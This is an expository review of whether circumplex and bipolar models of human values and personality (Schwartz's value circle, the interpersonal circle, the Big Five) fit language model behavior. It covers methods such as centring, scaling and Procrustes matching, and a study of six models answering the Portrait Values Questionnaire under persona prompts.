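# Whether bipolar circumplex models of human values fit language model behavior

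## The human models: the value circle, the interpersonal circle and two-ended traits

Some psychological models place human characteristics on a circle, where neighbours tend to go together and opposites tend to exclude each other. Others treat each characteristic as a line with two ends, or poles, such as introversion and extraversion. Three such models are widely used: the value circle of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem; the interpersonal circle, which covers social behavior and grew out of American clinical research in the 1950s; and the Big Five, a set of five broad personality traits.

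Researchers now apply all three human models to language models. They give a language model the human questionnaires, instruct it to behave like a person with a certain profile, or look inside it for something that corresponds to a trait. By doing this, they also adopt the geometry of the human models, but whether it fits language models is an open question.

Such a circle is called a circumplex, a term that Louis Guttman used in 1954. In a circumplex, the correlation between two variables falls as the angle between them grows. Circular order is a weaker claim, which means only that the variables fall in the predicted sequence around the circle. Bipolar opposition, where having more of one thing means having less of its opposite, is a stronger claim. Data can have circular order without bipolar opposition. This happens when every correlation is positive but opposites have the smallest ones,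 a pattern much like the one in human value ratings.

### Schwartz's value circle

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. In *Basic Human Values*, he derives ten values from people's needs as organisms, their need to coordinate with each other and their groups' need to survive. Conformity, for example, is needed because groups fall apart unless members restrain impulses that hurt others. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) gives the usual order around the circle, which the table follows. The table's last value, security, is next to its first, power, on the circle.

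| Value | Its goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
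| Universalism | Tolerance and care for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |

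The four regions form two axes. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, which here means order and resistance to change. Self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence, which means concern for the interests of others.

Schwartz explains why opposite values conflict by looking at single acts. Defying an authority expresses self-direction, and perhaps stimulation, but goes against conformity. Seeking success for oneself fits well with seeking power but is likely to get in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Schwartz (2022) adds that people can and do pursue competing values, though "not in a single act", through different acts at different times and in different settings. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) mentions general practitioners, who presumably need both achievement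 and benevolence to do their job well.

The theory is therefore primarily about acts. Deriving a correlation between people's ratings from it requires the further assumption that people who repeatedly have to choose between two values develop a lasting preference for one of them. This assumption is plausible, but it could be false even if the claim about acts is true.

Schwartz compares the circle of values to the circle of colours, which can be divided into any number of named parts, so the number ten has no deep significance. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle into nineteen values. It splits self-direction into thought and action, power into dominance and resources, security into personal and societal, conformity into rules and interpersonal, benevolence into dependability and caring, and universalism into tolerance,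 concern and nature. It leaves stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition whole. It also adds two values at the borders. Face (protecting one's public image) lies between power and security, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

### How well the circle holds in people

Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes what a person finds important, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves. Researchers then correlate the ratings across respondents and map the values so that those with higher correlations lie closer together.

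Schwartz and colleagues did this for the nineteen values with 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries, after dropping nine items that fitted badly. The four broad regions appeared in every sample. The one consistent fault in the finer order was that benevolence and universalism had swapped places, which put benevolence next to self-direction in all 15 samples, with a partial exception in three.

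A decade later Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed 53,472 respondents and reported that the nineteen values fell in exactly the theorised order across groups. This is impressive, though perhaps a little less so than it sounds, because their theorised order puts benevolence at the self-direction end, as in the 2012 data. Earlier results therefore seem to have helped settle the order that the later ones confirmed. Anyone who tests a language model against the value circle should say which version they mean. The list of nineteen also seems to apply across cultures, since Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, could measure all of them consistently among 9,590 Chinese respondents.

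Maps of this kind have a limitation that is easy to miss. They contain only relative distances. Two values can sit at opposite edges of the map because their correlation is strongly negative, or because it is weakly positive while all the others are strongly positive. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, therefore went back to the correlations themselves, in 376 samples from 104 countries with about 466,000 respondents. They first centred the ratings, which means that they subtracted each respondent's average rating from each of that respondent's scores. Their overall estimates for the four regions were:

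| Pair | Position on the circle | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | Opposite | −0.73 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposite | −0.56 |
| Openness and self-transcendence | Adjacent | −0.41 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Adjacent | −0.41 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Adjacent | 0.09 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Adjacent | 0.08 |

Opposite values correlated negatively in all 376 samples. If the structure were a true circle, the four adjacent pairs would have similar correlations, but two of them are clearly negative. The shape is closer to an ellipse, stretched along a line from values with a personal focus (openness and self-enhancement) to values with a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence). Adjacent regions were more independent of each other in richer countries, while in poorer ones the whole structure came closer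 to a single dimension.

Centring seems to produce most of the general negativity in the correlations. If four scores have the same spread and must add up to zero for every person, their six correlations must average −1/3, whatever values those people hold. The six estimates in the table average −0.32, close to this figure even though the regions have different numbers of items and so do not meet the conditions exactly. Centring does not determine which pairs are most negative, so the evidence for the circle lies in that ordering. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centring, almost all correlations turned positive, even those between opposites, but their rank order stayed similar.

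Borg and Bardi found the same pattern in five smaller samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. Between 76 and 100 per cent of the correlations among the ten raw value scores were positive, meaning that people who rate one value highly tend to rate them all highly. Many researchers regard this as response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says, and remove it by centring. Borg and Bardi think that some of it is real, since a person may care more about values in general. They also show that centring can change results substantially. In a meta-analysis they cite, valuing power correlates at −0.57 with the trait of agreeableness when the ratings are centred, and at −0.25 when they are not.

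In raw human ratings, circular order holds well but bipolar opposition mostly does not. Opposition appears when the ratings are compared by relative importance. Schwartz would say relative importance is the right measure because trade-offs between values guide behavior, and that seems fair for human behavior. But a negative correlation between centred scores is not enough to show that a language model treats two values as opposites.

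### Across persons and within one person

All the correlations so far compare people with each other, but Schwartz's explanation concerns what happens when one person acts. Results at one level may not hold at the other. In a standard illustration, faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster.

Some studies test whether an individual's own ranking of values fits the circle. Someone who puts security first, for example, should put conformity near the top and stimulation near the bottom. Rudnev and colleagues summarise two such studies. In one, the circle fitted the profiles of more than 70 per cent of European respondents quite well, though the fit was poorer in Southern and Eastern Europe. The other covered British, American and Iranian samples and found that almost every individual's priorities followed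 the circle. It used unfolding, a method that places people and values on the same map, with each person closest to the values they rate highest. Unfolding does not assume a circle, so this result is some evidence for one.

A profile describes a person's general preferences, not their conduct. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues distinguish value traits, which guide a person over time and across situations, from value states, which guide a single act in real time. Each can have a structure between persons and a structure within persons, giving four structures. The between-person structure of traits concerns whether people who generally care more about security care less about stimulation. The within-person structure of states concerns whether a person whose current act serves security is setting stimulation aside at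 that moment.

Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, compared all four structures. Their three partly overlapping samples had 449, 293 and 218 adults. Participants filled in the questionnaire at three time points some weeks apart, and each time they also reported for a week which values mattered in what they were doing. The four structures were stable over time, and each agreed with Schwartz's circle "to some degree" but also deviated from it. Skimina and colleagues argue that the structure of states within persons addresses the theory most accurately. If they are right, most of the evidence for the value circle, including the largest surveys, bears on the theory only indirectly.

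### The interpersonal circle

The interpersonal circle describes how people behave toward each other. Its axes are dominance (dominant to submissive) and warmth (friendly to cold or hostile), which some psychologists call agency and communion. Acton and Revelle (2002), in *Interpersonal Personality Measures Show Circumplex Structure Based on New Psychometric Criteria*, trace the circle to work by Freedman, Leary, Ossorio and Coffey in 1951. The underlying theory is that everything people do with each other serves to maintain self-esteem and avoid anxiety, and that personality is a person's habitual ways of doing this.

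Researchers usually divide the circle into eight segments, or octants, each a blend of the two axes. Markey and Markey (2009), in *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex*, use these names and angles:

| Angle | Segment | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Warm-agreeable | Warmth |
| 45° | Gregarious-extraverted | Warmth and dominance |
| 90° | Assured-dominant | Dominance |
| 135° | Arrogant-calculating | Dominance and coldness |
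| 180° | Cold-hearted | Coldness |
| 225° | Aloof-introverted | Coldness and submission |
| 270° | Unassured-submissive | Submission |
| 315° | Unassuming-ingenuous | Submission and warmth |

This is a more demanding model than Schwartz's, which fixes only the order of the values and not the distances between them. Here the spacing is equal, segments at right angles should be unrelated, and opposite segments should correlate negatively. To score a respondent, one standardises the eight segment scores (z) and combines them by their angles (θ):

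Dominance = 0.3 × Σ z sin θ

Warmth = 0.3 × Σ z cos θ

The assured-dominant segment, at 90°, has a sine of 1 and a cosine of 0, so it counts fully toward dominance and not at all toward warmth. The unassured-submissive segment has a sine of −1 and counts fully against dominance. This builds bipolar opposition into the score, so a respondent who endorses both dominant and submissive statements ends up in the middle of the scale, as does one who rejects both. This may rarely matter among people, but it could matter a great deal for a respondent that tends to agree with everything.

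Markey and Markey wrote a questionnaire of 32 short phrases, four for each segment, and used answers from 501 adults to choose them. In one half of that sample, correlations ranged from −0.44 to −0.64 between opposite segments and from −0.14 to 0.12 between segments at right angles. The segment scores are plain averages of ratings, without centring, so opposite segments correlate negatively even in raw scores, which is not the case for values. One likely reason is that nearly all values are desirable, so people can endorse the whole list, while few would call themselves both warm and cold-hearted.

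The four opposite pairs have an average correlation of −0.55. This correlation is weakened by noise in the four-item scales, which have an average reliability of about 0.64 in this sample. Dividing −0.55 by 0.64, the usual rough correction for noise, gives −0.86, compared with −1 for perfect opposites.

The questionnaires may produce a circle partly because researchers chose items that fit one. Markey and Markey picked items that fell in the right places on the circle, and earlier questionnaires were built in much the same way. But the pattern also appeared in 274 students who had played no part in the selection, where 283 of 288 predictions about which correlations would be larger than others were correct. Earlier researchers had often judged by eye whether a plot looked round, so Acton and Revelle tested criteria on simulated data and then applied them to five older questionnaires, all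 of which passed. Perhaps the strongest evidence comes from a list of interpersonal problems. Researchers collected its items from the complaints of psychotherapy outpatients without a circle in mind, though later researchers did choose the 64 items that fit one.

### The Big Five and the dispute over opposite ends

The Big Five personality traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability) and openness to experience. Openness to experience overlaps with Schwartz's openness to change but differs from it, because Schwartz's term describes a group of values. Questionnaires normally treat each trait as a single dimension. They mix forward-keyed items, where agreeing indicates the high end of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreeing indicates the low end, and flip the reverse-keyed answers before averaging.

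Two of the five traits also belong to the interpersonal circle. Markey and Markey located extraversion at 43° and agreeableness at 317°, almost at right angles to each other and roughly halfway between the axes of warmth and dominance. The other three traits had little relation to the circle. Either pair of axes describes the same plane of social behavior equally well, so what counts as an "end" of a trait depends partly on which pair one chooses.

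Psychologists disagree about whether the ends of a trait are true opposites, and part of the disagreement is about question format. Lewis Goldberg developed standard lists of adjectives to mark the five traits, in both bipolar and unipolar versions. On a bipolar scale, the respondent picks a point between two adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and cannot choose both. With unipolar markers, the respondent rates each adjective separately, so researchers can test whether the two are opposites. In Goldberg's 1992 comparison, the unipolar markers identified the five factors more robustly. That is a reason to prefer unipolar markers, but it does not show that the traits lack opposite ends, since separate ratings of "silent" and "talkative" can still correlate negatively, and generally do.

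A second proposal keeps the opposites but arranges trait words in ten circles. Trait words are usually arranged by simple structure, in which each word belongs to only one factor, but many words are blends of factors. Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg took the five factors two at a time, which gives ten planes, and placed words around a circle in each. "Talkative" falls close to pure extraversion, while other words fall between two traits. In this model, every trait word has a region directly opposite it, even if the language has no good word for that region.

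Others hold that the low and high ends of a trait are separate tendencies. Someone who seldom talks may like silence or may only lack the urge to talk, but both cases get the same score on a two-ended scale. The same person can also be outgoing at work and withdrawn at home, and can accurately agree with both descriptions. If the two tendencies are separate, a single score loses this information.

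The dispute is hard to settle because response bias produces the same pattern as separate tendencies do. A habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content pushes all correlations upward and makes opposites look more independent than they are. Borg and Bardi cite a case in which raw ratings from people with little formal education did not show the five factors, but the factors appeared "with textbook-like clarity" once the researchers had corrected for each person's average rating. Some apparent failures of bipolarity therefore come from the way people fill in forms, though not necessarily all of them. The correction itself also pushes correlations down, as it does with values.

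### Language models and three separate claims

A language model is a neural network that takes text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text by many authors. To predict this text well, the network has to learn how different sorts of people write and what they tend to care about. At this stage it can continue a sermon or a sales pitch, but it has no consistent manner of its own. In instruction tuning, the developers train it further on examples of requests with good answers, and commonly on ratings of its own answers, until it responds as a helpful assistant. It keeps much of its earlier ability to write like different people. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person or character, such as a retired soldier or a student activist. With such prompts, a researcher can collect answers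 from a thousand characters without changing the model.

This gives the question of fit three different meanings, which are easy to run together.

The first is that a model has learned the human structure, for example that power is close to achievement and far from universalism. This would not be surprising, since descriptions of Schwartz's theory are all over the internet and the relations are also implicit in how people use the words. People know these relations too. In seven studies with 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil, Coelho and colleagues asked people how similar values are in meaning, or had them sort values into piles, and obtained maps broadly like Schwartz's circle. But knowing how values relate is different from holding them in that pattern. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the judged similarity between two values was only modestly related to the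 gap between their importance ratings (r = −0.26).

A model may also be able to play people whose values have this structure. If told to play someone who values tradition, it would rate stimulation lower without further instruction, and its ratings across many personas would form a circle. This circle would describe how the characters differ from one another, just as a structure across persons describes how people differ. It would depend on how the researcher chose and described the characters as well as on the model, and it would provide little evidence of how the model answers without a persona.

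The last claim is about default behavior, meaning what a model does when no one has assigned it a persona or a value. For the claim to hold, the model would have to make the trade-offs itself across situations, giving up some novelty when it acts for the sake of security. In this respect, a single model is more like one person than a population. The closest human comparison is therefore the structure of one person's behavior from act to act, for which there is the least human evidence.

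## How a circular or two-ended structure is tested

To say that data form a circle is to make a claim about a table of correlations, so it helps to know what table a perfect circle would produce. The simplest model has two constants:

correlation = c + a · cos(angle)

The angle is the distance between two variables around the circle. Its cosine is 1 at 0°, 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°, so *a* determines how steeply the correlation falls as the angle grows. The constant *c* is the same for every pair.

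Take the ten values of Schwartz's circle and space them evenly, 36° apart. Two choices of c and a give these correlations:

| Angle between two values | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, a = 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| c = 0.5, a = 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |

The correlations fall at every step in both rows, so the rows have the same circular order, but only the upper row has bipolar opposition. Power and universalism are on opposite sides of the circle. In the upper row, people who rate power above average always rate universalism below average. In the lower row, someone's rating of power doesn't predict their rating of universalism, and no pair of values correlates negatively.

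Both rows count as a circumplex. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) point out in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* that opposite variables in Guttman's model can correlate negatively, positively or not at all. Acton and Revelle (2004) add in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure* that researchers on personality and emotion usually assume a correlation of −1 between opposites. They note that correlations could also run from 0 to 1 when a general factor raises or lowers all scores together, and give cognitive ability as an example. A finding that a language model's answers "form a circumplex" therefore does not show whether opposites exclude each other.

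A two-ended trait is the same model with only two points, 180° apart, so its poles correlate at c − a. If c and a are both 0.5, the correlation is 0 and the poles look like separate tendencies, even though their content is fully opposed. One way to separate the two constants is to compare forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items.

### What centring does

To see where c comes from, write a respondent's score on a value at angle θ as the sum of two parts:

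score = √c · G + √a · (U cos θ + V sin θ)

Each respondent has their own G, U and V, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. G moves all of a respondent's ratings up or down together, while U and V determine which side of the circle the respondent prefers. Across respondents, the ratings have exactly the correlations in the table.

Now centre the scores. Around an evenly spaced circle the cosines add up to zero, and so do the sines, so a respondent's average rating is just √c · G. Subtracting it leaves only the second part, which correlates as cos(angle). Centring therefore turns the lower row of the table into the upper one. It would do the same if c were 0.9 and a were 0.1, where the raw ratings of opposite values correlate at 0.80. (With unevenly spaced values the result is only approximate. Schwartz's list of nineteen has more values on the social side of the circle than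 on the personal side, so the average leans that way and centring also removes a little of the circle.)

Centring also makes correlations more negative whatever the data, as the four value regions showed, and this holds for any number of scores. If k scores add up to zero for every respondent, their sum has no variance. With equal variances s² and an average correlation r, the variance of the sum is k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s², which is zero only if r = −1/(k − 1). The average correlation must therefore be −1 for two scores, −0.33 for four and −0.11 for ten. In the upper row of the table, each value's correlations with the other nine add up to −1, which gives the same average of −0.11.

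Centring is most misleading when there are only two scores. If a researcher centres a warmth score and a coldness score on each respondent's average of the two, the centred scores will correlate at exactly −1, even if the ratings are random numbers. With k scores, where k is greater than two, a negative correlation between opposites is evidence of opposition only if it is clearly below −1/(k − 1), and even then only of opposition in relative importance.

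There are still good reasons to centre: it reduces response bias and makes a circle easier to find. Acton and Revelle simulated 384 datasets with known structures and found that centring made most of the working tests better at detecting a circle. Centring removes any general factor and does little harm when there is none. They strongly recommend it when used properly.

Centring discards each person's average rating, which can be informative. Borg and Bardi found that the average rating correlated at 0.98 or higher with the strongest single dimension in the raw data, which accounted for 27 to 46 per cent of the variance. In a European survey of 54,673 adults, people with higher average ratings also reported more sense of direction in life (r = 0.22). Self-direction correlated with sense of direction at 0.23 before centring and 0.11 after. Rudnev (2021) notes in *Caveats of non-ipsatization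 of basic values* that centring remains routine in value research despite such criticism.

The same uncertainty applies to a language model that rates every value highly. It may tend to agree, or it may really treat all the values as important, and centring removes the evidence for both. The guide to circumplex, a package for the statistics program R, therefore warns users not to interpret the near-zero average of a centred profile as a finding. Anyone testing bipolar opposition should report both raw and centred correlations.

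### Maps and how to compare them

The value maps described earlier usually come from multidimensional scaling, which places one point per value on a plane and moves the points until their distances match the order of the correlations as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is called stress, and lower is better. The acceptable level depends on the number of points. Coelho and colleagues used limits of 0.13 for 10 points, 0.24 for 16 and 0.37 for 57.

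Such maps can support circular order but cannot establish bipolar opposition, because they contain only relative distances and so cannot be used to estimate c. One standard way to turn a correlation r into a distance is √(2(1 − r)). For both rows of the table, this gives exactly the distances between points on a circle. The two circles differ only in size, which the program discards.

The order of the values around the circle is better evidence than the circular shape, which is not strong evidence by itself. Steinmetz and colleagues cite work showing that multidimensional scaling is biased toward circular arrangements. Borg and Bardi describe a similar problem in unfolding, which maps people and values together. If the researcher converts ratings to distances in a way that makes all distances nearly equal, the values form a circle with the people bunched at its centre, and the fit looks excellent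 for any data. Centring the ratings also makes maps rounder. In all six of Borg and Bardi's samples, a perfect circle fitted the centred ratings better than the raw ones (in the largest sample, stress was 0.045 for centred ratings and 0.101 for raw ones), although maps that were free to take any shape fitted the centred ratings slightly worse.

Researchers use Procrustes matching to compare a model's map with a human one. They bring both maps to the same centre and size, then rotate one, flipping it if necessary, until the sum of squared distances between corresponding points is as small as possible. On the usual scale, the remaining sum is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with nothing in common. Some researchers instead report a correlation, which is the square root of 1 minus the remaining sum.

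The program can rotate and flip the map freely, so even unrelated maps match to some extent. To get a random baseline, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels on one map, redoes the matching and records the leftover mismatch. For maps about as wide as they are high, the average mismatch is roughly 1 − 1.5/(k − 1), where k is the number of points. That gives 0.92 for nineteen values, 0.83 for ten and 0.50 for four. With nineteen values, about one shuffle in twenty would get below 0.80. Ignoring rotations and flips, there are 181,440 ways to order ten points around a circle but only three ways to order four, so a third of all shuffles match perfectly when four regions sit at the corners of a square. Finding the four broad value regions in the correct order is therefore very weak evidence.

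*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) aligned maps of nineteen values from six language models with a human map. For Google's Gemini Pro, the mismatch remaining after alignment was 0.11 with one kind of persona prompt and 0.71 with another. The paper gives no random baseline. If the maps were scaled in the usual way, 0.11 is a close match to the human map, and 0.71 is a poor match but still better than about 99 per cent of random shuffles.

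A theory can beat the baseline and still be wrong in detail. In one of their studies, Coelho and colleagues asked people in Britain and Brazil to place 57 specific values along Schwartz's two axes. The placements correlated with his model at 0.73 in Britain and 0.72 in Brazil, both highly significant. Yet eight values in Britain and nine in Brazil fell on the wrong half of their axis, and Coelho and colleagues concluded that the data did not clearly support the oppositions.

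### Fitting a circle to the correlations

Michael Browne, a statistician, proposed a model in 1992 that works on the correlations themselves. It extends the cosine model:

correlation = ζ₁ · ζ₂ · (β₀ + β₁ cos(angle) + β₂ cos(2 · angle) + …)

The weights β are nonnegative and add up to 1. β₀ and β₁ play the same roles as c and a, and the later terms allow the correlation to fall faster at some distances than at others. Each variable has its own ζ, between 0 and 1, which measures how closely it follows the circle. The program estimates the angles, the weights and the ζ values that best reproduce the observed correlations.

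From these it also computes the correlation between two variables at 180°, after removing random error. This correlation would be −1 for the upper row of the table and 0 for the lower row. It may be the most useful single number for distinguishing circular order from bipolar opposition, as long as the researcher fits the model to raw scores. Centring removes c, so the correlation inevitably looks more like opposition.

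A researcher can also require equal spacing, equal ζ values or both, and see how much worse the model fits. The quasi-circumplex version, which leaves spacing free, is the fair test of Schwartz's theory, while the interpersonal circle has to meet the stricter version with equal spacing.

Confirmatory factor analysis is more general. A factor is an unobserved variable that explains why several items correlate. The researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor, and the program finds the strengths of these links, called loadings, that best reproduce the data. For a two-ended trait, one model has a single factor with positive loadings for words like "talkative" and negative loadings for words like "silent". A rival model has two factors and estimates the correlation between them. If that correlation is close to −1, the second factor is unnecessary. For a circle, the researcher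 can fix the correlations among the factors to a circular pattern. Steinmetz and colleagues describe how Schwartz and Boehnke tested the value circle this way, and object that the test pooled 46 samples and so could not show differences between cultures.

Both methods produce the same kinds of fit index. The guide to circumplex gives these conventional thresholds:

| Index | What it measures | Usual threshold |
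|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Misfit, adjusted for the complexity of the model | Up to 0.08 is adequate, above 0.10 is poor |
| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Typical gap between observed and predicted correlations | Up to 0.08 |
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a model in which all variables are unrelated | About 0.95 or more |

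The RMSEA thresholds are only conventions. The statisticians who proposed them called them "based on subjective judgment". The index also tends to reject true models in small samples.

Human data often fail to meet these thresholds too. Steinmetz and colleagues collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering 251,239 people, and sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns. Browne's model with free spacing both fitted well and adequately matched Schwartz's order in only three clusters. In 2002, Acton and Revelle fitted the model to seven samples for the interpersonal circle. With equal spacing and equal ζ values, the RMSEA lay between 0.092 and 0.163, so no sample met the threshold. When they allowed unequal spacing, four did. Failing such a strict test does not by itself set a language model apart from people. A fair comparison would run the same test on human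 answers to the same questionnaire.

### Spacing, radius, rotation and order

Acton and Revelle tested criteria, some new and some from earlier work, for a more exploratory check of whether variables form a circle at all. Researchers first extract two factors from the correlations and plot each variable on a plane, using its loadings as coordinates. They then check three properties.

- **Equal spacing.** The gap test computes the variance of the angles between neighbouring points. If the points are evenly spread, it is zero.
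- **Constant radius.** The Fisher test divides the standard deviation of the points' distances from the centre by their mean. A circle gives a small value and an ellipse a larger one.
- **No preferred rotation.** The rotation test turns the two axes in small steps and measures at each step how far the points lie on an axis and not between the two. If the points are bunched at the ends of two axes, some rotations fit much better than others. In a circle all rotations fit about equally well.

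Constant radius is not enough to show that a structure is circular, since four tight bunches of points can all be equally far from the centre. In the simulations, the Fisher test distinguished circles from ellipses but not from bunches. Distinguishing circles from bunches requires one of the other two tests. Acton and Revelle tried ten criteria, and five worked.

In their 2002 study, the rotation test detected 31 per cent of simulated circles in raw scores and practically all of them in centred scores, at the usual significance level. With raw scores, one of the two factors extracted can be a general factor, and the test is then applied to the wrong plane. But after centring, a good result on these criteria is compatible with any value of c. Two of the five older interpersonal questionnaires that passed did not have evenly spaced segments.

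The cutoffs for the gap test also depend heavily on the number of variables. According to the guide to the circumplex package, a circle is almost certain if the raw-score result is below 0.01 with 64 or 128 variables, or below 0.35 with eight. The package therefore classifies only sets of eight scales. That suits the interpersonal circle, but anyone applying these criteria to ten or nineteen values has to simulate new cutoffs.

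A simpler test checks only the order of the correlations. The researcher lists every prediction of the form "these two neighbours should correlate more highly than those two opposites", counts how many are correct, and compares that count with the counts for shuffled labels. Markey and Markey, for example, found 283 of 288 predictions correct. The test needs no cutoffs, and adding a constant to all the correlations doesn't change the result, so it is probably the best test of circular order for language model data. The lowest possible p-value is about 0.0004 for eight variables but 0.33 for four, so four regions can never give a significant result.

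### What counts as one respondent

Each of these correlations is computed across respondents, so a researcher studying language models has to decide what counts as a respondent. It may be a model, a repeated run of one model, or a persona that a model plays, and responses vary for different reasons in each case.

Models differ because their developers chose different data, sizes and training methods. A correlation across models shows which ratings rise and fall together under those choices. Many models are also closely related, such as successive versions from one company, so a sample of thirty models may provide much less information than a sample of thirty people.

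Repeated runs differ because a model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature of zero the runs are nearly identical. At this setting, Rozen and colleagues could not compute correlations for one of their models when it was prompted without a persona, because some values received the same rating in every run. At higher temperatures the ratings vary, but the variation has little to do with lasting preferences. Part of it is noise, and part may arise because a model keeps its answers consistent within a conversation, so that a high rating for tradition that came up by chance lowers a later rating for stimulation. Such consistency would be different from what value surveys measure in people.

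When a model answers as different personas, most of the variation in its answers comes from the descriptions the researcher supplies. Rozen and colleagues collected 300 questionnaires for each type of prompt. One type assigned the persona one of about 20 values, so each value had roughly 15 runs. Runs with the same assigned value are close to copies, so the effective sample size is nearer to 20 than to 300. Fit indices and p-values that assume 300 independent respondents would make the results look more certain than they are.

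A structure found in one of these units may not hold in another, and pooling them can hide both structures. Suppose several models each play many personas. Within every model, ratings of power and benevolence correlate at −0.6 across personas. The models' average ratings of the two values correlate at 0.9, because some models rate everything higher than others do. If the variation within models and between models is equally large, the pooled correlation is (−0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.15. The two values would then look nearly unrelated, even though they are correlated both across personas and across models.

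For default behavior there may be only one respondent, and then there is nothing to correlate across. One can still test whether its profile of ratings fits the circle, by fitting a single wave:

score = average + amplitude · cos(θ − peak)

A profile that fits has its highest ratings around one point of the circle and its lowest on the far side. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (Borg, Bardi and Schwartz, 2017) tested individual people's profiles by unfolding, with the favourable results already described. Fitting a wave to a profile also needs a baseline, because the wave can partly fit noise. For random ratings, it explains 2/(k − 1) of the variance on average, where k is the number of values, or 22 per cent with ten values and 11 per cent with nineteen. A good fit would show only that one set of stated priorities has the right shape. Testing whether the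 model acts on one value at the expense of its opposite requires situations in which it cannot act on both.

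## Value questionnaires answered with and without a persona

The most direct way to look for the value circle in a language model is to give it the same questionnaire psychologists give people. Rozen and colleagues did this with six models: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. All six date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind current models. They were given the 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has three items for each of the nineteen values. Each item is rated from 1 to 6, where 6 means the closest resemblance to the respondent.

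Each model answered all the items at once, under five kinds of prompt:

- Basic: the ordinary instructions and nothing else.
- Names: answer as a person with a given title and surname.
- Demographic: answer as a person with a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, chosen at random.
- Generated persona: answer as a character whom the model had earlier described in two or three sentences.
- Value anchor: answer as a person who holds one value, described by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws".

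Rozen and colleagues ran each prompt 300 times at temperature 0 and 300 times at 0.7. For each set of 300 runs, they correlated the nineteen value scores, turned the correlations into a map and aligned it with the map for the 53,472 people in Schwartz and Cieciuch's survey. The table shows the remaining mismatch, first at temperature 0 and then at 0.7. A lower number means a closer match.

| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Generated persona | Value anchor |
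|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
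| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.19 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.17 |

The paper also reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the human map and the value-anchor maps. Each correlation is almost exactly the square root of (1 − mismatch), using the mismatches in the last column, so the mismatches are on the usual scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, randomly shuffled maps of nineteen values average about 0.92, and one in twenty falls below 0.80. Five of the eleven results for the basic prompt are therefore no better than chance. The best of the eleven, 0.42 for Gemma 2 9B, is much better than chance, but the same model got 0.82 at the other temperature.

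With a value anchor, every model's mismatch with the human map lies between 0.10 and 0.23, but for some models other personas did about as well. Gemma 2 27B came slightly closer to the human map with demographic details (0.15) than with a value anchor (0.17), and GPT-4 did equally well with a value anchor and with characters it had written. Rozen and colleagues also tested the two Llama models by presenting the items one after another, and the value-anchor mismatches stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

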